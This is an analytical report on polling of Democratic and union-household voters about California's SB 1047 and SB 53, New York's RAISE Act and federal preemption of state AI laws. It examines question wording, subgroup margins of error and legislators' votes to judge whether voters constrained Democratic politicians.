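# Democratic and union-household opinion on state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

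## The bills, the polls and what it means for voters to constrain a politician

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts safety duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In 2024 and 2025 the Democratic legislatures of California and New York passed three: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In 2025 Republicans in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI at all, which is known as federal preemption. Organisations with a stake in the results paid for most of the polls on these bills and on preemption.

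Both governors who had to decide on the state bills were Democrats. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, and Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act only after cutting it back, although some polls had found strong public support for such laws. This raises the question of whether Democratic voters and union households, traditionally part of the party's base, had any influence over the Democratic politicians who opposed or weakened these bills.

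### The four measures

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to be able to shut the models down, write and follow a safety protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

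Newsom then convened a working group of academics, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for how well they do it. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

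In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. The version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's weaker wording, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated some provisions back in. The final law, summarised in Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), caps the fines at $1 million and $3 million and replaces the ban on deployment with duties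 to publish and follow a safety plan. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

By contrast, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had put into President Trump's budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had made the ban their top priority. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) attributes the amendment removing it to Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins and Democrat Maria Cantwell. The push for preemption continued after the vote. Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs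 sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was pressing Congress for a preemption statute, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), published shortly before New York's June primary, found little progress on it in Washington.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
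| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate strikes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 9 December 2025 | New York's legislature delivers the RAISE Act to Hochul |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments agreed |
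| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the RAISE amendments |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

A poll can only influence a decision that comes after it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after it passed. Hochul had six months to decide on the RAISE Act because the legislature did not deliver it to her until December, according to the bill history in Plural's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025).

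The bills also changed while pollsters were asking about them. The New York State Senate's 3 June 2025 print of the RAISE Act required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. The text that passed nine days later contained neither provision. Respondents who said they supported "the bill" were therefore supporting whichever version the pollster had described.

### How pollsters break down an answer

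Most surveys on these measures are issue polls, in which the pollster describes a policy and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. A crosstab is a table that splits the answers by group. The Siena Research Institute (2025), an independent institute that polls New York State, published a typical set after interviewing 802 registered voters on 10–12 November 2025. The poll did not cover AI, but its crosstabs have the relevant layout, with a row for each answer and columns for categories such as party, sex, ideology, union household and region. Forty-three percent of the whole sample had a favourable opinion of Hochul, compared with 61 percent of Democrats and 16 percent of Republicans.

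In a poll's results, "Democrat" can refer to party registration or party identification. Party registration is the official record of the party a voter chose when signing up to vote. Party identification is the respondent's answer when a pollster asks which party they belong to or feel close to. The two groups overlap heavily, but some people register as Democrats to vote in a closed primary and think of themselves as independents. Some pollsters also ask independents which party they lean towards and count them with that party, which makes the group larger and usually less partisan.

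The union column needs more care because political reporting uses "union" for three different groups. Union members belong to a union. A union household is one in which the respondent or anyone else belongs, so the column includes people such as a nurse's husband, who may never have been to a union meeting. Union leaders are the officers who decide what an organisation endorses and whom it lobbies. When the California Assembly committee's staff listed labor among the supporters of SB 53, they were recording the position of organisations. That listing is good evidence of what a politician heard from the labor movement but poor evidence of what union members thought, since leaders can take a position on a technical bill without asking their members.

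Not all union households are Democratic. In the Siena poll, 55 percent of respondents from union households preferred Hochul for governor and 32 percent preferred Elise Stefanik, the Republican. To show what Democrats in union households think, a pollster has to report their answers separately. Siena's tables are unusually detailed but don't include this breakdown, partly because the group would be very small.

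### The arithmetic of a subgroup

The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could have moved a result, because the pollster talked to some people and not others. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, and for an answer near 50 percent, where the margin is widest, it is roughly

98 ÷ √n percentage points,

where n is the number of people in the group. To halve the margin, a pollster must interview four times as many people. Take a poll of 800 in which half the respondents are Democrats, a fifth live in union households, and half of that fifth are union members themselves:

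| Group | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 800 | ±3.5 points |
| Other households | 640 | ±3.9 points |
| Democrats | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| Union households | 160 | ±7.7 points |
| Union members | 80 | ±11.0 points |

The difference between two groups has a larger margin of error than either group's figure, because chance can push one figure up and the other down. That margin is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared margins. For union and non-union households it is √(7.7² + 3.9²), or roughly 9 points, so a smaller gap between them could be due to chance.

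These are best cases, because the formula assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on things like age, region and education. Weighting corrects for the people who were hard to reach, but it makes the result depend more on fewer respondents. For 802 people the formula gives 3.5 points, but Siena reported 4.0 after weighting, about the same as for a random sample of 600. Siena also took 299 of its respondents from an online panel, and the formula is only an approximation for panels that people choose to join.

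About 240 people in Siena's sample, or 30 percent, lived in union households. If weighting increased their margin of error in the same proportion as the full sample's, it is a little over 7 points, and a gap between union and other households must be nearly 9 points to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Hochul's favourable rating was 37 percent in union households and 46 percent elsewhere, a gap just large enough to be significant. But Siena asked about forty questions, so chance alone would produce about two significant gaps even if the two groups held the same views. Union households were also 5 points more likely than others to say they would vote for Hochul, a difference well within chance. Reporting only one of these results could make union voters look either hostile to the governor or fond of her.

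Even a small sample can show where a majority stands. If 75 percent of 160 people supported a bill, the true figure would probably lie between about 68 and 82 percent, a majority either way. Union-household results can usually show whether most people in such households favour something when opinion is lopsided, but they can seldom show whether those households differ from others.

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for how the question is worded. Two sponsors may get opposite majorities on the same bill, each with a margin of 3.5 points, if one describes it as a safety test for dangerous systems and the other as a burden on start-ups. In polls paid for by an interested organisation, wording is often a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error.

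### Three tests of constraint

Suppose the figures are sound and most Democratic voters did want a given bill. Their opinion constrains a Democratic politician if it makes him or her act differently than he or she otherwise would have, or pay for refusing to. Three tests can be put to the record:

- **Knowledge.** Did the politician know the opinion before deciding? A poll in the newspapers or in a letter to the governor's office counts for something, and a public remark about it counts for more. A poll that came out after the decision counts for nothing.
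- **Change.** Did he or she change course after the opinion became known?
- **Cost.** Did those who defied it lose votes, office or standing in the party?

The tests are separate. A governor who knew what voters wanted and vetoed the bill anyway would fail the test of change. But voters would still have constrained him if they punished him for the veto, because the next governor would take note.

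Agreement between what voters want and what politicians do does not show that voters constrain politicians. The Senate's vote on the moratorium is the clearest case. Every Democratic senator and nearly every Republican senator voted to strike it, so a poll showing that Democratic voters disliked the moratorium would match the Democratic vote without explaining it. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors had written to Congress against the provision, and that parents whose children had died after online harms had also appealed to lawmakers. Democrats also opposed the budget bill as a whole. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that every House Democrat voted against the final version, which no longer contained the moratorium. Democratic senators would very probably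 have voted the same way even if their voters had never heard of the moratorium. Agreement can also arise because voters take their view of an unfamiliar bill from the politicians they already trust.

A politician's change of course can also be misleading evidence of voter influence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill, a year later, but the second bill required much less of developers. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes SB 1047 as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists, and reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that Meta called it a step in a positive direction. Softer industry opposition would explain the signature without any influence from voters. Crediting voters would require some evidence that their opinion affected the decision.

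When a politician acts against the polls, the evidence about whether voters constrain her is ambiguous too. Hochul weakened a bill that had public support, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her stated reason, that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That could mean voters did not constrain her, or that she would have vetoed the bill outright without them. To know which, we would have to compare what she did with what she would have done had voters been indifferent, which nobody can observe.

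Constraint is hardest to detect when a politician expects voters to be angry and so never takes the unpopular step. Voters have constrained that politician, but there is no change of course to find. Failing to find a change is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, and much depends on whether voters punish politicians who defy them on AI. If they never do, a sensible politician has little to fear in advance. Voters can punish a candidate over a bill only if they care about it enough to let it decide their vote, which pollsters call salience, and only if the ballot offers them a choice on it. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, Bores, the co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran against several opponents, and his main rival had also supported the act.

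## SB 1047: six polls with opposite results

In six polls between May and September 2024, support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Organisations that wanted AI regulation ran or paid for five of them, one in partnership with a critic of the bill. A business group that opposed the bill promoted the sixth.

Two of the organisations were co-sponsors of SB 1047. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that help a legislator develop and promote a bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, paid for a statewide poll in May, according to The American Prospect. That poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), found that 77 percent of likely voters and 82 percent of Democrats supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned YouGov in September to survey registered voters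 nationwide. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found support from 78 percent of registered voters and 85 percent of Democrats.

Three of the polls came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants AI regulated and says its mission is to channel public feeling about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found in July that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Among Democrats, 71 percent supported it and 10 percent opposed it. AIPI's *Poll*, from early August, found 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with 72 percent of Democrats in favour. AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports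 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with 68 percent of Democrats in favour.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), by the polling firm Bold Decision, found the opposite, with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. It gave no breakdown by party. The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted this result just before the legislature's final votes and got it into Politico's California newsletter.

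| Poll | Backer | Dates, 2024 | Sample and margin | Support–oppose | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 77–not given | 82 in favour |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | 59–20 | 71–10 |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | 65–25 | 72 in favour |
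| Bold Decision | Promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | 28–46 | Not given |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters, ±3.1 | 78–12 | 85–7 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | AIPI | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | 62–25 | 68 in favour |

The Democratic figures are less precise than the totals. AIPI's July margin of 5.2 points is what a simple random sample of about 355 people would have, which means the weighting was heavy. If 45 percent of the respondents were Democrats, the margin on their answers was nearly 8 points. The differences among AIPI's three Democratic figures, 71, 72 and 68 percent, could therefore easily be due to chance.

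The pollsters may also have meant different things by "Democrat". YouGov classified only 49 of its 1,136 respondents as independents, so it must have counted people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. AIPI did not specify whether it used party registration or identification.

Californians did not become more favorable to SB 1047 between AIPI's July and early August polls, although total support rose from 59 to 65 percent. Opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 percent, because far fewer respondents said they were unsure. Among those who took a side, support was 75 percent in July and 72 percent in early August. A further AIPI poll, which The American Prospect reported at the end of August, put total support at 70 percent.

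### How the wording changed the answer

The polls differed mainly in what respondents read before they answered. Opinion cannot have moved fast enough to explain the Bold Decision result. AIPI finished interviewing on 5 August with the bill 40 points ahead, and Bold Decision started four days later and found it 18 points behind. Nor does the choice of likely voters explain it, since Binder and the joint AIPI poll also questioned likely voters and found large majorities in favour.

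| | Binder, May | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill named? | No | Yes | Yes, with its full title |
| Who has to comply | Developers of "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| What they have to do | Test for safety risks and, if a test reveals a catastrophic danger, add "reasonable safeguards" | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, conduct audits, certify compliance |
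| Enforcement | The attorney general could hold them accountable | A new state agency, and fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars | A new state board, and civil suits by the attorney general |
| Reasons in favour | AI could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Reasons against | None | Companies could leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" | The bill could concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI |
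| Result | 77 percent support | 28 support, 46 oppose | 62 support, 25 oppose |

Bold Decision did not tell respondents that SB 1047 was about safety. They read that a new agency would determine how AI models could be developed, and that the law would require small start-ups to risk enormous fines. But the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated cost of any model then known, as The American Prospect noted. The bill also covered versions of models above that threshold if a developer had spent more than $10 million on further training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the points that opponents had misrepresented throughout the debate.

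A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied to the Prospect that the question came directly from the language of the bill. That is partly fair. Until Wiener amended it on 15 August, the bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state government, so the question's reference to a new regulatory agency had a basis in the text. The reference to start-ups is much harder to defend.

The question before it also mattered. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and 80 percent had agreed that it was very or somewhat important for the state to lead the industry. They then read a warning that the bill might drive jobs away. Pollsters call it priming when an earlier question brings to mind a consideration that respondents then use to answer the next one.

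AIPI's July survey gives some idea of which phrases lowered support. Its respondents also read that the bill might push companies out of California, create needless red tape, and hurt small developers most. They still supported it by 59 to 20 percent, so the argument about companies leaving was not enough to turn people against the bill when they had also read the case for it. AIPI then asked about the provisions separately. "Safety measures" for advanced models had 74 percent support and 5 percent opposition, while the Frontier Model Division had 53 percent support and 13 percent opposition. Mentioning a new state body evidently reduces support for a bill, but in July most of that lost support shifted to unsure rather than opposed.

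The remaining differences are that Bold Decision presented the fines on start-ups as a fact about the bill and gave respondents no reason to support it. Either could have produced most of the swing. None of the published polls randomly assigned respondents to versions that differed in one phrase, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

Wiener called Bold Decision's question the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen. Strictly speaking, a push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers spread hostile claims while pretending to conduct a survey, whereas Bold Decision interviewed a normal sample and reported the answers. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told the Prospect that the question was badly biased and that it was surprising that only 46 percent opposed the bill. That figure is less surprising than it sounds because 26 percent chose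 "neutral", and 62 percent of those who took a side opposed the bill.

The memo's summary is less defensible than its table. Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would harm innovation, jobs and the economy. None of the five questions in the memo was about this concern. It appeared in a paragraph that respondents were asked to react to.

Binder's wording was one-sided in the other direction. Respondents read about blackouts and biological weapons, then about "reasonable" safeguards. They read nothing about audits, a new state division, the cost of complying or objections to the bill. It is hard to oppose testing a product that might destroy the power grid, so the 82 percent support among Democrats mostly shows that they liked the bill's purpose.

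YouGov's September question repeated Binder's description almost word for word, after an introduction noting that the bill could have effects nationwide. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) says the national results echo Binder's. They show that the description also appealed to voters outside California. But the 77 and 78 percent results came from nearly the same favourable question, so neither can be used to check whether the other was inflated.

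The 80 percent in that headline comes from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no option for the undecided. Among Democrats, 90 percent chose signing. When AIPI asked Californians nearly the same question in July and let them say they were unsure, 66 percent of Democrats wanted Newsom to sign, 7 percent wanted a veto and 27 percent did not know. Without the undecided, AIPI's figure is also 90 percent. The two polls covered different populations, so the close match is partly luck, but the missing option probably explains most of the 24-point gap.

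YouGov also told its respondents that the bill would create a publicly owned computing centre for AI research, and asked again. Support for signing fell from 80 to 72 percent, and from 90 to 85 percent among Democrats. The same people answered both questions within a minute or two, so sampling error cannot explain the fall.

One-sided questions seem to raise support for a frontier AI bill more among Republicans than among Democrats. In AIPI's July survey, 83 percent of Democrats supported safety measures when they read no opposing argument, and 71 percent supported the bill after reading both sides. For Republicans the figures were 66 and 44 percent. This may be why Binder found a gap of only 9 points between the parties and called the agreement rare in such polarised times, while AIPI found a gap of 27 points in July. Democratic support was steadier, at between 68 and 85 percent in every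 poll that reported it.

### The question both sides wrote

AIPI presented the September poll as a response to criticism of earlier polling on the bill. Its own July question was open to criticism because, although it gave both sides, it had opponents accusing the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", a phrase that could easily put respondents off the opponents. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, and Ball wrote the new questions together. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post from a supporter of the bill, calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study designed jointly by people who disagree about the answer.

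Respondents read a paragraph of almost 150 words. It described the burdens Binder had left out, including audits, certification and a new state board, and then gave an argument from each side. Sixty-eight percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans supported the bill.

This is the best single estimate of Democratic opinion on SB 1047. Ball had good reason to reject wording that favored the bill, and Colson to reject wording that hurt it. The legislature had also passed the bill by then, so respondents were judging the final version, which was awaiting Newsom's decision. Binder, Bold Decision and AIPI's first two polls had all asked about the bill before the August amendments. If Democrats were again 45 percent of the sample, the margin of error on their figure is about 5 points, which puts their support between 63 and 73 percent.

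A survey by universities with no stake in the bill also found majority support. *Poll* (Hetrick, 2024), a news report from the University of Southern California, gives the results of the survey, which the university ran with California State University, Long Beach, and Cal Poly Pomona. They interviewed 1,685 likely California voters on 12–25 September, and 56.9 percent supported SB 1047 while 14.7 percent opposed it. Support was 5 points lower than in the joint poll, but the bill's lead was bigger because many more people had no opinion. The report has no party breakdown, so it cannot replace the joint poll as a measure of Democratic opinion. It came out on 30 September, the day after the veto, so Newsom could not have read it in the news before deciding.

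The joint poll also has limits. Ball helped write the questions, but AIPI announced the results under a headline about how many more voters supported the bill than opposed it. The interviews were only online and in English, whereas Binder also interviewed people by telephone and in Spanish.

The choice of opposing argument matters more. Respondents read that SB 1047 could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. This was a serious objection among people who worked on AI, but it must have been obscure to most voters. The question summarised the expert debate fairly, but it left out jobs and companies leaving the state, which a business group campaigning against the bill would put in its advertisements.

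The order of the arguments may have raised support for the bill a little. In the question as AIPI printed it, the opponents' case comes first, and the last thing respondents read before answering was that "California must ensure that AI developers are taking safety precautions". Pollsters often reverse the order for half the sample because the last argument can influence answers more. AIPI did not mention doing this in its announcement.

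Finally, even a perfectly fair question would have measured reactions to a paragraph about the bill, because many respondents had probably never thought about it before. The July survey illustrates how readily people give opinions in that position. Thirty-eight percent of respondents were unsure whether their legislators should vote for SB 1047. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure". Practically everyone picked one of the three, and 60 percent chose "just right".

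Polls on the details of a bill call for caution. In early August AIPI asked about changes that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. Fifty-five percent of voters wanted the bill left as it was, and 23 percent wanted it less strict. Fifty-six percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16 percent wanted to remove it. Colson described the results as an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version. Ten days after the interviews ended, Wiener, the bill's author, removed the division. Few Californians probably noticed, and the 56 percent probably hadn't known of the division before AIPI told them about it.

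The sponsors described the totals in equally strong terms. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* calls July's 59 percent "an overwhelming majority". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, also described support as overwhelming when it published the survey in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The 39-point lead is large, but more than a fifth of the sample had no view.

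### From supporting the bill to voting on it

The July survey is the most useful for judging how much Democratic support was worth to a politician, because AIPI asked the same people about the bill, about the decisions that politicians faced and about their own votes. Its Democratic respondents answered as follows:

| Question | For the bill | Against | Not sure, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
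| Do you support the bill? | 71 | 10 | 19 |
| Should Newsom sign it? | 66 | 7 | 27 |
| Should your state legislators vote for it? | 56 | 10 | 34 |
| Would you be more or less likely to vote for a representative who supported it? | 47 | 11 | 42 |

Support falls by 24 points from the top of the table to the bottom, but opposition hardly rises. Many Democrats who liked the bill were unsure whether their legislator should back it, or would not have let it affect their vote. The same people answered all four questions, so the decline is more reliable than an equal difference between two polls.

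The 10-point gap among Democrats between wanting Newsom to sign and wanting legislators to vote yes is odd, since the bill could only reach Newsom if legislators passed it. Among independents and Republicans, the two answers were within 2 points of each other. The question's wording may explain the gap. AIPI asked what Newsom should do "if the state legislature passes" the bill. Democrats control California's legislature, and some Democratic voters may have taken its approval as a recommendation. If so, part of their support for signing reflected trust in their party rather than a judgement about AI.

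The last row shows that among Democrats who said SB 1047 would affect their vote, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one. This may not mean that voting for the bill would help a Democrat in an election. Respondents had already answered a dozen questions about SB 1047, which made it more prominent in their minds than any election would. They also did not have to weigh it against housing, abortion, or a candidate they already liked. AIPI acknowledges that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

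AIPI also limited its question to rewarding a representative who supported the bill. It did not ask whether voters would punish one who opposed it, or whether a veto would affect their view of Newsom. Punishment for opposing the bill matters most for whether public opinion constrains politicians. A voter may be pleased with a legislator for backing a safety law and still forgive another for voting no, so the 47 percent does not estimate how much support a Democrat would have lost by opposing SB 1047.

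Answers to such questions also depend heavily on wording. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) polled 902 Californians with the firm BSP Research and found that eight in ten Latino voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Latino voters in California lean Democratic, and these respondents preferred Kamala Harris to Donald Trump by 60 to 28. According to Economic Security Project Action, the poll also found 75 percent support for SB 1047. Eight in ten is far above AIPI's 47 percent of Democrats, probably because few people would oppose making AI safe and trustworthy. When the foundation asked about the most important issues facing the country, respondents overwhelmingly named the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy.

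The published crosstabs show little about which Democrats felt most strongly. AIPI broke down its July results by age, sex, race, education, party and work in the technology industry, but not by union household or by subgroups of Democrats. In YouGov's national tables, 78 percent of union households supported the bill, the same share as in other households.

### When voters learned who was on each side

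Voters who know little about a bill often judge it by who supports it, which political scientists call taking a cue. The joint AIPI poll provides the only published evidence of how Democrats might have responded to cues on SB 1047. After answering the question on the bill itself, respondents weighed a longer set of arguments for and against it. They also read who was on each side and chose between the two.

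The supporters in that question included a majority of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and SEIU California, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union. The critics included two prominent Democrats, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, as well as academic and civil society organisations, start-ups and investors.

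| Joint poll, September 2024 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 68 | 53 |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments–opponents' arguments | 61–24 | 46–35 |
| Agree more with named supporters–named critics | 50–32 | 47–38 |

The bill's lead among Democrats fell from 37 points on the question about arguments to 18 on the question about backers. Its lead among Republicans barely changed, from 11 points to 9. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to support the bill, but only 3 points more likely to side with its supporters when shown the backers' names.

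The names could plausibly have this effect, because they told a Democrat who had never heard of SB 1047 that Pelosi opposed it and that Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported it. If this changed respondents' views, prominent Democrats could reduce Democratic voters' support for a bill by opposing it, and would have less to fear from those voters than the earlier figures suggest.

But this was not an experiment, so the fall might have had other causes. Respondents read new arguments along with the names. Critics now warned of burdensome regulation and harm to start-ups, which are more familiar complaints than the centralisation of power. Supporters now also claimed that the bill would keep California at the forefront of innovation. The task had changed too, since people can support a bill and still dislike its supporters. Respondents had also read several rounds of objections by then,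 to a bill that many had first heard of a few minutes earlier.

Even if the names did cause the fall, we cannot tell from the poll which names were responsible. Pelosi may have drawn Democrats to the critics' side, or Musk may have driven them away from the supporters'. Other names, such as SEIU California and the Democratic majority in the legislature, should have helped the bill among Democrats. To separate these effects, a pollster would have had to split the sample at random, showing one group the arguments alone and other groups the same arguments with different names attached. Any difference between the groups beyond the margin of error would then be due to the names. This poll shows only that half of Democrats still sided with the bill's supporters after learning that Pelosi and Breed did not, while a third sided with the critics.

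## The Democrats who opposed SB 1047, and Newsom's veto

About three-quarters of the Democrats in the state Assembly voted for SB 1047. The Democrats who opposed it from outside the legislature, and so had no vote, included Pelosi and Breed, whom the joint AIPI poll listed among the bill's critics, and eight other California Democrats in Congress who asked Newsom to reject it.

### How Democratic legislators voted

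The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records the members' names but not their parties. Adding the parties gives this result:

| | Yes | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Low represented part of Silicon Valley, but Bains came from Bakersfield and Valencia from Anaheim. Marc Berman of Palo Alto, also in the Valley, voted yes, as did both of San Francisco's members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting.

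Nine Democrats had no recorded vote, which had the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 yes votes, a majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, however many members take part. Two of the nine were ill that day. The other seven have recorded votes on the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, so they probably chose not to take a side. One of the seven, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding over the chamber at the time.

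Some of the bill's supporters may also have hesitated. An early KQED report, *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, put the Assembly vote at 41 to 16. Members can add their votes after a roll call if that doesn't change the outcome, so seven supporters probably waited until the bill had enough votes to pass.

Of the Democratic legislators who cast a vote on SB 1047, 87 percent supported it. In AIPI's July poll, 88 percent of Democratic voters who took a side also supported it. But a Democrat had written the bill and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas voted for it, and either of these could have persuaded Democratic legislators regardless of the polling.

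The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and approved the final version 30 to 9 on 29 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which does not list senators' individual votes. Republicans then held nine of the 40 seats, so probably few if any Democrats voted no. But Senator Scott Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. If even one Republican voted yes, at least one of the nine no votes came from a Democrat.

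### The objections from Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she supported regulating "demonstrable risks to public safety" but that this bill would create unnecessary risks for the public and for California's economy. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) quotes her letter. She also warned that companies would have to follow guidelines that did not yet exist, and that California could become as unattractive to AI developers as Europe, according to Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, warned in a statement that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with legitimate concerns about AI.

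On 15 August, eight of California's 40 House Democrats sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto the bill. They were Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes the letter as a rare intervention by members of Congress in state politics.

The eight members wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). If experts have not agreed on how to test a model for catastrophic dangers, a developer cannot be sure its tests will satisfy the law. The members also called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks".

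Nancy Pelosi followed a day later with the *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic reported in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). She wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought the bill was "more harmful than helpful" to that aim.

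Critics also worried about open-source AI. CalChamber Alert, a California Chamber of Commerce publication, printed Lofgren's criticism alongside that of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would hurt students and researchers, who depend on models that others release and already have far less data and computing power than large companies. The final bill partly answered this objection by limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control, but a company might still stop releasing models openly for fear of being liable for what others did with them.

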